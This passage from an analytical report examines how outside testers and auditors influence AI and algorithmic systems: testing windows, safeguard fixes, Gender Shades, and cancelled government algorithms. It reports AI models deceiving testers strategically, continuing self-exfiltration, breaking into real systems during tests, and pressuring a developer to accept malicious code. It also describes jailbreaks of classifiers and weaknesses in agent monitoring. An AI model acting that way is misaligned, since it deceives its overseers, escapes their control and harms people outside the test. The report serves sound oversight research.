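| 3 days | 5% | 0% |
| 7 days | 11% | 3% |
| 28 days | 37% | 32% |
| 180 days | 95% | 95% |

The Code's 20 business days correspond to the 28-day row if automated tests run through weekends. Even then, testers would miss this fault more often than not. Six months, the period reported for GPT-4, would almost certainly be enough to find it.

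The 60 days are an illustrative assumption, and the results depend on it. If testers needed a week on average, they would find the fault within 28 days 98 percent of the time. If they needed a year, that would fall to 7 percent. Real models have many faults, and testers find the easy ones first, so a short test can turn up many faults and still miss the worst one.

Testers realistically need time to set up before they can start testing. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. They rely instead on existing tools, which tend to reveal only obvious weaknesses. In theory, four teams with a week each would do as well as one team with four weeks, but only if they search in different ways. Each team also has to spend some of its week setting up.

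Longer tests also make more work for developers' staff, who have to supervise the testers, keep the model available and protect it from theft or leaks. A delayed release gives competitors time to catch up. Charnock and colleagues think companies could reduce the administrative work by following common standards and appointing one person to deal with testers, as firms in other industries do. That would not reduce the pressure from competitors, which a company cannot remove by itself.

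### Time to fix what testers find

A developer also needs time to act on a finding. Suppose testers have the 28 days in the example and the fault takes 14 days to fix. The developer can fix it before release only if testers find it in the first 14 days. The chance of that is 21 percent, compared with 37 percent for finding it at any point in the 28 days. If testers had only seven days, the developer would have to postpone the release to fix the fault.

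METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 came six days before the model's release. In that time a company could probably adjust a filter or restrict a feature. Retraining would be much harder, because post-training alone took nearly two weeks for the largest K2-Horizon model, and a retrained model needs new tests.

In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but only delaying the model's release protects people who would otherwise use the faulty version.

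Testing an earlier checkpoint gives the developer more time, but the results are weaker evidence about the final model. Further training may remove a fault that testers found or introduce a new one. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly even within the 20 business days before release.

In the Financial Times report, a former OpenAI technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the finished model, while the company said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. If OpenAI was right, the tests were good evidence about the released model, but they came too late to influence much of its training.

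One compromise is to test more than once. Red-teamers of GPT-4o received versions from different stages of training, and outside testers of GPT-5 had both early checkpoints and candidates for the final release. Automated tests are fairly easy to repeat on the final model, but weeks of work by human experts are harder to repeat, so those experts may have to concentrate on the faults they found the first time.

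### Moving outside tests into training

All these arrangements are based on the assumption that the danger begins when the public can use a model. In 2026 Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or the company's own tests. Axios quoted his argument the week after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing.

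Employees may also use a model widely before outside testing ends. According to the Future of Life Institute, this happened with GPT-5, while xAI said all outside tests of Grok 4 ended before broad internal use. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. This added an earlier check, but OpenAI controlled it.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it would let outside groups assess models during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the plan, it named no partner and set no terms of access. The terms matter because an assessor who sees a checkpoint every month and can report to senior managers has a chance to influence the rest of the training, while one who sees a single checkpoint and has no right to publish may have less influence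 than a tester just before release. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also describes doubts about the science of such testing and the independence of the testers, which an earlier start would not resolve.

annawang (2026) makes a more detailed proposal in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of a model. For a fixed period after that, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. The rule would cover models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait, and an auditor could make an exception in an emergency.

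The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered pausing training too but decided against it, partly because that would give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. Allowing training makes the proposal more practical but leaves part of Hobbhahn's concern unanswered. The Hugging Face break-in happened during safety testing, which the rule would allow from the first day. Preventing that kind of harm requires secure test environments as well as earlier tests, and Chan doubts that anyone can reliably contain a system much more intelligent than its makers.

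Outside testers also have to choose which checkpoints to test, because training produces many versions of each model and they already struggle to test one properly. Fast development makes this harder. A September 2026 commentary on Astra, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, claims that Astra's successor already existed and that OpenAI could do most of the training for it within a week. If so, a tester who took the Code's full 20 business days to test one checkpoint could finish after OpenAI had trained the next model.

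## What AI companies changed after outside testing

When outside testers find a fault in time, AI companies usually respond by changing the safeguards around the model. They have sometimes also changed the model's training, but there is very little evidence that a tester's finding has delayed a launch. Most accounts of these changes come from the companies, so it matters who says that a finding caused a change.

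### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models partly with Constitutional Classifiers, a system that looks for jailbreaks and blocks them. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is especially dangerous because it works for many different harmful requests.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several early versions of this system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found weaknesses both before and after the company deployed the classifiers. They had access to unprotected, partly protected and fully protected models, and to a list of weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. They could also see the scores the classifiers gave their attempts, which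 helped them find where the system was vulnerable.

Anthropic dealt with most of the findings by patching a flaw or improving what the classifiers could detect. Blocking one universal jailbreak on its own, however, would have left related attacks open, so the company decided to "fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture". This changed the protections around the models, not the models themselves. Anthropic gives no date for the finding, so the redesign may have come before or after a launch.

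Anthropic is the only source for the claim that the testers' finding caused the redesign. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute worked with Anthropic but refers readers to the company for details. The claim is still fairly convincing because it links a specific finding to a specific change, and because a company would have little reason to falsely admit that its own staff had missed a serious weakness.

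### OpenAI's safeguards before and after release

In May 2025 the UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. OpenAI sometimes built a special version of the system so the testers could follow up on an earlier result.

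The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's software, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it revealed places where harmful material could pass through unchecked. Tests of the model alone would probably have missed these.

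OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods and after setting off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off its account bans for them, so a real attacker would probably have lost access before succeeding. However, OpenAI had also run three other testing campaigns, totalling more than 5,000 hours, so the institute can't take credit for all the improvement.

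The most serious flaws CAISI found were in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system worked, but it found the flaws later, when it tested the released version. The two security flaws would have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then they developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

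The quick repair is a good example of late input that worked. CAISI could demonstrate the attack on the real product, and OpenAI could correct the software without changing the model. But people were already using the product, so the flaws briefly put them at risk. A one-day software repair is also weak evidence of how quickly a company could remove a tendency that a model learned in training.

OpenAI had made similar changes before earlier launches. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes testers who got past the protections against sexually explicit images in DALL-E, the company's image generator. OpenAI strengthened the protections before release. Testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used the testers' recordings to develop safeguards and build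 tests that check whether the model is using an approved voice. Those tests can be run again on later models, so one finding may affect more than one launch.

A more recent case comes from the testers themselves. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives these dates:

- 26 October: SecureBio received access;
- 30 October: it sent OpenAI its preliminary findings;
- 6 November: OpenAI supplied updated versions;
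- 13 November: SecureBio delivered its final report;
- 17 November: OpenAI released the model.

The most important finding was that when OpenAI turned off its outer layer of biological classifiers, an early version of the model rarely refused the dangerous requests in one of SecureBio's tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. All the versions SecureBio tested had the same underlying checkpoint, so OpenAI may have made this change without retraining the main model.

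With every safeguard on, the system had refused the requests from the start. The change therefore made no difference to an ordinary user on this test, but it added a backup in case the classifiers failed.

OpenAI's description of its changes is less specific about the cause. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after it saw them becoming easier to jailbreak. This could be the change SecureBio prompted, a different one, or a response to several tests at once. Someone who read only OpenAI's description might not realise that an outside group had reported a problem with refusals less than three weeks before launch.

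### Expert testers and the training of GPT-4

Testers can influence training only if they get access to the model early enough. Ahmad and colleagues list four stages of access, from a model without any safety measures to the released product. Findings from the first stage can inform the earliest rounds of post-training. At the last stage, testers see exactly what the public uses, but only after its release.

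The company chooses the model's purpose and most of its data before even the earliest of these stages. This helps explain why the known changes to training concern the model's behaviour rather than its basic design.

In an early example, the experts OpenAI recruited starting in August 2022 tested GPT-4 for risks in areas such as chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says the company used their observations to retrain the model, for instance to refuse harmful requests. Some of the testers' prompts went into the training data.

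OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. But that figure reflects all the company's safety work, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of the reduction came from the outside experts' work.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4, partly to find problems its own staff might have missed. Apollo put the model in invented situations where deceiving people or sabotaging their work would help it reach a goal. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue its goal "at any cost".

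The checkpoint deceived people strategically more often than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up the deception when questioned afterwards. Apollo did not think the checkpoint was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised against deploying it inside or outside the company.

Anthropic published this advice in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and said the findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen in the same checkpoint. In their tests, early versions of the model would follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the system, and would even help plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic thought this excessive obedience explained most, but not all, of what Apollo had found.

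While investigating the problem, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful instructions of this kind. The company put it back, but did not believe that its absence was the only cause, and made several other changes to the training. In one set of tests, early checkpoints had obeyed harmful instructions almost every time, while the final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

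These were real changes to the model, but Apollo's advice probably was not the main reason for them. Anthropic does not say it was, and its own staff had found alarming behaviour that pointed to the same cause. Apollo contributed a comparison with other companies' models and a clear outside recommendation. These may have made the problem seem more urgent, though the system card does not establish this.

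Anthropic released a later checkpoint, after further training, instead of the one Apollo had objected to. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, so it is unclear whether Apollo would have objected to that version too. Based on its own tests of similar situations, Anthropic believed the final model behaved roughly like others already in use.

That belief may have been correct, but a second round of Apollo's tests would have been much better evidence, especially about the part of the problem that Anthropic did not attribute to obedience. Restoring the missing dataset was meant to make the model less obedient to harmful instructions, and might have done little about any other cause of its deception.

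Anthropic also found that once Claude Opus 4 believed it had begun copying itself out of the company's servers, it would usually continue. The company trained against this only near the end of development, so the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. Anthropic considered the risk small because its security was strong enough to stop such an attempt.

Retesting a model does not always show whether a fix worked. In a UK AI Security Institute test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models had noticed they were being tested.

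### Decisions about release

OpenAI asked outsiders about launch timing as early as GPT-4. The company worried that releasing a powerful model would speed up AI development and push competitors to lower their safety standards, a danger it called "acceleration risk". It recruited forecasters with strong records in prediction contests and asked how different launch plans would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, and so would publicising the model less than GPT-3.

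This was a prediction, not a recommendation to wait, and a company could accept it and still decide that the benefits of launching earlier were greater. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work after developing the model, partly because of the same concern, and it called its method of forecasting acceleration experimental. Still, the outside input favoured a delay, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the extra six months. Its system card questions how much quieter publicity would achieve but gives no reason for rejecting the delay.

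The same document contains a second warning that did not delay the launch. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. The versions it tested were ineffective at this, but the centre could not test the final model or train the model further to see what it might be capable of. The system card says the centre would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but OpenAI launched GPT-4 without those tests.

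Outside findings may have had more effect on the conditions under which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company applied stricter safeguards and security measures than it had for earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Several outside testers had said that the model's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic also had evidence from its automated tests and a trial with human participants. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, and the system card does not say how much weight they gave each source of evidence.

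In 2026 companies postponed launches, but they credited their own staff. On 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* likewise describes the decision as the company's own.

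Two months later, Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found its classifiers for detecting misuse "were not yet at the standard" needed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company also limited employees' use of the model and might extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January.

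There is no documented case from 2026 of a company delaying, narrowing or cancelling a launch because of an outside tester's finding. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview based on its own assessment.

Outsiders may still have played some part. Anthropic had given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access (discussed in a later section), and their staff could have contributed to what "we found". Both delays also followed months of reports about AI models breaking into real computer systems. OpenAI announced its delay the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump. Such political pressure is also outside influence, but it differs from a tester finding a fault and the company agreeing to wait.

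One reason for the lack of cases may be that no outside body has set a level of risk at which a launch must stop. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, said that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds". Without them, a tester can describe a danger, but the company decides how much is acceptable.

Outside testing has also covered companies' internal practices. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise for METR that found new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. OpenAI has since said that it patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

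### One-off tests and continuing work

Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded from working with government testers that an ongoing partnership achieves more than a single test before a launch. Anthropic says this is because testers get to know a system well enough to find more complicated weaknesses. At critical times, Anthropic's engineers and the testers were in touch every day.

Testers who keep working with a company can also check its fixes. When the UK institute attacked a new version of OpenAI's safeguards, it could see whether a fix had failed or created another problem. Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4, by contrast, ended with a warning about a version that would soon be out of date. SecureBio spent only three weeks on GPT-6.2 Astra, much less time than the UK institute spent with OpenAI, but it tested a second version and could confirm that the refusals had improved. Even one retest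 can therefore provide much of the benefit of continuing work.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to one-off tests. Government testers had unusually deep access and knew a great deal about national security. They were also mostly testing safeguards, which engineers can change without retraining a model. Apollo was studying a tendency to deceive, which is harder to measure and remove. A longer partnership might have led to a retest of Claude Opus 4, but the tendency would still have been harder to fix than a faulty filter.

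OpenAI measured part of its monitoring against a set of jailbreaks that the UK institute had found. A system could do better on that set and still be vulnerable to new attacks. The institute also kept trying to invent attacks, which was a better check because the testers could adapt as the safeguards changed.

Testers who work alongside engineers for months may also become less independent. They learn which faults the company can easily fix and may start to look for those. The OpenAI partnership concentrated on biological misuse, as OpenAI's own policies defined it. Someone worried about a different use of the product, or about whether OpenAI should release it at all, would have needed another way to raise the concern.

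A company or government can end a testing partnership at any time. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. The companies launched those models on 22 September.

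The exclusion was partial. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, includes the UK institute's finding of misaligned behaviour, according to Mowshowitz's review. But if testers miss a model or two, they have to catch up on changes they would otherwise have followed as they happened. Much of the value of continuing work comes from the knowledge testers build up by following these changes, which they cannot get from a single late invitation.

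### Which cases companies publish

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of working with government testers. Both companies described faults they had corrected or were correcting, and both recommended this kind of partnership to others. Neither account gives the number of findings the company decided not to act on.

Published cases are good evidence of what outside testing can achieve, but they cannot show how often a company acts on testers' reports. Suppose testers report 100 faults to each of two companies, and one fixes 90 while the other fixes 30. If each publishes only a few of its successful repairs, the two accounts could look almost identical. OpenAI says that "some" of the UK institute's reports led to each type of fix, which leaves open whether any led to no change.

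Testers could supply the missing details, but they often have reasons not to. Their access depends on the company's goodwill, and a full description of an unfixed flaw might help criminals. The UK institute's statement about its work with the two companies was only a few paragraphs long. SecureBio's report is more useful because it covers what was wrong, when OpenAI learned of it and how the next version behaved.

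The published record also leaves out some successes. A company may keep quiet about a repair because explaining it would reveal how its defences work, or because it considers the change too minor to mention. It may also describe a tester's finding as its own. Interviews with testers and engineers might uncover such changes, as they did in the Danish study of environmental assessments.

Companies sometimes publish advice they did not follow, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4 forecasters. Anthropic published Apollo's objection to Claude Opus 4 although it could expect unfavourable headlines. Other disclosures come only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI revealed testers' doubts about an overly flattering version of GPT-4o after withdrawing it.

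A simple log of testers' findings would make the evidence much stronger. It could record the date of each finding, the seriousness of the fault, the company's response and any retest results, without explaining how to exploit the fault. Researchers could then calculate how often companies act on findings, and whether they do so less often when a launch is days away.

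## Audits and incidents after release

Outside testers need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model, but anyone who can buy a finished product can test it and publish the results. A well-known pair of audits suggests that testing at this stage can lead to more than small repairs, even though the developer has already made the main design decisions.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

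In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii sold the programs to software developers for use in other applications. Existing test sets often contained few women or darker-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one from photographs of members of parliament. Their study, *Gender Shades* (2018), found large differences between groups. Megvii's program, Face++, for example, misclassified 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but 34.5 percent of darker-skinned women, according to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits.

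The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named all three publicly in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | In the 2017 audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
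|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women but no lighter-skinned men.

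The audit probably caused much of this improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and the gaps at Amazon and Kairos in 2018 were about as large as the other companies' had been a year earlier. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products could also have been improving from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also chose the two for specific reasons, Amazon because it was promoting its product to the police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

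Kairos knew about the problem and seemed to take it seriously, but it still had a large gap six months after the results became public. Reading about a competitor's fault may motivate a company less than seeing its own name in the headlines, though Kairos is a small firm and may have needed more time.

The improvement may also be narrower than it appears from the numbers. The companies did not have the test photographs, but the published paper explained how to recreate the set, so they could have tuned their products to it. The results also depend on the scoring method. On its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, but it counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 percent. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and got 16.97 percent.

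*Saving Face* (2020) describes a later test of products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. By then Amazon had also released a new version in response to an audit, but no earlier audit had covered Clarifai. Clarifai's product had noticeably larger gaps in classifying gender than the other two, which repeats the original pattern with a different company. But all three products did worst at estimating age, which the earlier audits had not tested, and Amazon's and Clarifai's were only slightly better than chance on that task.

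Companies had therefore improved most on the task outsiders had measured. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for African American and Asian faces than for white faces.

The companies made their most drastic decisions in June 2020, during protests over racial equality in the United States. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let the police use its product until Congress regulated the technology. *Two-Face* (2021) counts IBM's exit among the positive effects of the audits. The protests seem a more immediate cause, because IBM had known the audit's findings for two and a half years. But the audits had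 given campaigners evidence to use when political pressure came.

### Sixty-one cancelled government systems

Public agencies have often responded to problems with a system by abandoning it. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. More than half were in policing and law, and 12 dealt with welfare benefits and fraud.

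Agencies cancelled 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and only three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition, which some of the police forces may already have tried. Excluding these 18 cases, 72 percent of the cancellations came after the system was in use.

Redden and colleagues recorded the factors behind each decision, and most types of outside pressure appear often. A single system could have several.

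| Factor in the decision | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
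| Other | 5 |

The most common factor was an agency's own doubt about whether the system worked, though agencies did not necessarily find the problems themselves. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and government reviews or legal challenges helped end 18. In many cases the public learned from journalists that the system existed. An agency under pressure may also find it easier to call a system ineffective than to admit that it discriminates, so the official reason may understate the critics' influence.

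Courts mattered less than the total of 19 legal actions suggests, because nine of those were city councils banning facial recognition or predictive policing. About ten were lawsuits or formal complaints. Most of the challengers were people the systems had harmed, or organisations such as unions and civil liberties groups.

Court challenges could take so long to succeed that the harm was already widespread by then. Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme, and a Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud both wrongly accused thousands of people and left them to prove their innocence. Robodebt ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

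The list can't show how often outside pressure succeeds, because it doesn't include systems that agencies kept despite the same pressure. Redden and colleagues found their cases in 2020 by asking experts and searching public sources, so they would have missed most projects that agencies dropped quietly. This probably partly explains why the list has so few systems cancelled during development.

An agency can get some of the benefit of an outside audit before it commits to a system. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent review during its trial of a predictive policing system, and the review informed the state's decision not to adopt the system.

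An audit of a released product can also inform early decisions about other products. Redden and colleagues found 13 American cities that had banned facial recognition, and they describe Buolamwini and Gebru's work as particularly influential. Campaigners had spent years pressing for such bans, so the audit was not the only cause. But for a city that had not yet bought the technology, the audit came early enough to affect whether to use it at all.

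### Why organisations abandon algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) compared successful and failed campaigns against algorithms. Of the 40 campaigns studied, 24 ended with an organisation abandoning the system in at least one place. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so this 60 percent success rate shouldn't be taken as typical.

Publicity often sped up the decision. Oregon's human services department had piloted an algorithm to predict child maltreatment for four years, and decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a story and a US senator began asking questions. Court cases usually took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their legal team spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to reach a settlement.

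Organisations could drop a standalone product, such as a chatbot, much more easily than an algorithm that other procedures depended on. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials had to find another way to make the decisions, for instance by training human assessors. Organisations also dropped consumer products faster because users could see what was going wrong, whereas people assessed by an agency may not know that it uses an algorithm.

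Public notice can help outsiders act sooner. Missouri published its plans for a home-care algorithm before using it. Home-care nurses then filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that legal aid groups and researchers could estimate the algorithm's effects. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations that disclosed their plans early sometimes abandoned the algorithm before it could harm anyone.

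Abandonment seems to be a rare response to public criticism. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) found 91 abandoned systems among 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies, or about 4 percent. The true share may be higher, because the database may not record everything that happened after an incident. Organisations had dropped 85 percent of the 91 systems after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, and feedback or protest from outside the project to about half.

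Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI systems, with very different results. The 28 respondents described 12 abandoned projects, at least nine of which ended before deployment, and five that they thought their organisation should have abandoned. Across these 17 projects, they cited technical or other development problems in 14 cases and a lack of resources in nine, but ethical concerns in only three. Eight cases involved feedback from stakeholders, who can include customers and the company's own staff.

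The survey is small, and its respondents volunteered through professional networks, but it suggests that many early cancellations never reach public databases and that outside criticism plays a smaller role in them than in the famous late ones. Public explanations may also be incomplete. Critics accused Stanford University's language model Alpaca of producing misinformation, but the university mentioned the cost of running the model in its public statement about withdrawing it.

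Some systems continue under a new name or in another place after an organisation stops using them. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program for predicting crime, its maker changed its name to Geolitica. Another company later bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and still maintains versions of the software. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh.

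Stopping a system also does not undo its past decisions, and most of the organisations that Johnson and colleagues studied did not reopen them. British exam boards were an exception. They replaced A-level grades assigned by an algorithm with grades based on teachers' assessments. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes another example, in which a Dutch agency gave its data to outside auditors. The auditors found that the agency's algorithm for checking student grants was discriminatory, and their findings led to redress for the people affected.

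### Warnings and incidents in 2026

A serious incident can change a company's behaviour faster than an audit can. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed between late July and early September that Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests in four cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic changed its testing set-up afterwards.

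OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It then resumed training without live internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Outsiders had warned of the general danger. In March the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes, the closed environments where people test them. In April it reported that an agent in one of its own sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite the institute's precautions.

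However, these warnings did not identify a fault in any particular company's tests. Measuring whether agents can break out of a sandbox would not have revealed Anthropic's configuration error, because the models did not need to break out. A company could have heeded the March warning by building a stronger sandbox and still connected it to the internet by mistake. Rein and Kaufman's exercise for METR, described in the previous section, did find specific weaknesses at OpenAI, but in how the company monitored its agents.

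AISI's own experience suggests that companies' reluctance to listen was only part of the problem. The institute had no commercial reason to ignore its own research, but it still learned from an incident what its precautions had missed. In early July it described an exercise in which its engineers had used leading models to search its research platform for configuration errors. Yet during one of the institute's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 pressured a real software developer to accept malicious code. On 1 October the institute published an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

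OpenAI had more direct warnings before its September pause. One was the Hugging Face break-in. Another came soon afterward, when Marius Hobbhahn warned about harm during training in a comment quoted by Axios. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, but it moved its most advanced training off the live internet only after another incident.

This sequence suggests that companies act more readily on their own incidents than on warnings. But it leaves out any warnings that worked, because a company that repaired its sandbox after reading about AISI's benchmark would have had no break-in to report.

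In late September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A secure test environment without internet access limits the damage from such attacks but does not remove a model's tendency to attempt them. Changing that tendency would probably require changes to the model.

### Withdrawals, patches and new designs

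Amsterdam withdrew its welfare pilot, while OpenAI patched the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Many responses to outside input after release follow one of these two courses. Withdrawal is the largest change possible, so outside input at this stage does lead to more than small repairs. Fewer developers seem to keep a system but change its target, data or inputs.

The studies of cancelled systems can't establish how rare such redesigns are, because they mostly leave out redesigned systems. Chappidi and Singh, for example, excluded systems that an organisation had only updated. The effects of audits are almost as hard to trace. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of 341 academic papers and of audits by journalists, law firms and others, found that an academic audit's effects are often unclear when it is published. The most visible changes tended to follow audits that named their targets and drew attention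 from journalists, activists and regulators.

The pattern has several counterexamples. One is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the medical software company Epic supplied to several hundred American hospitals. After independent investigations found flaws, Epic rebuilt the model with different inputs and a different target variable, and recommended training the new version on each hospital's own data. Johnson and colleagues class this as a repair, but it changed almost every major design decision except the model's purpose.

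IBM and Microsoft both implied that more diverse training data had played a large part in improving their face-analysis products. This created a new problem, because IBM built a dataset of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users could not have known they were contributing to facial recognition. HireVue, which makes software for screening job applicants, made a narrower change by removing facial analysis.

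These companies wanted to keep selling their products, and they could correct the faults their critics had found without giving up the products' purpose. The face-analysis companies could also release a new version within months, so an audit that came too late to change one version could still improve the next. Critics of police surveillance often did not want the police to use facial recognition at all, so making it equally accurate for everyone would not satisfy them, and only withdrawal or a ban would.

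## Why a trained model is costly to change

Epic, IBM and Microsoft could build new versions of their products partly because each product did one narrow task. A large language model is harder to replace because it takes far more computing power to train and customers build their own software around it. This is an example of path dependence, in which earlier choices narrow later options because switching becomes harder.

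### Arthur's model of lock-in

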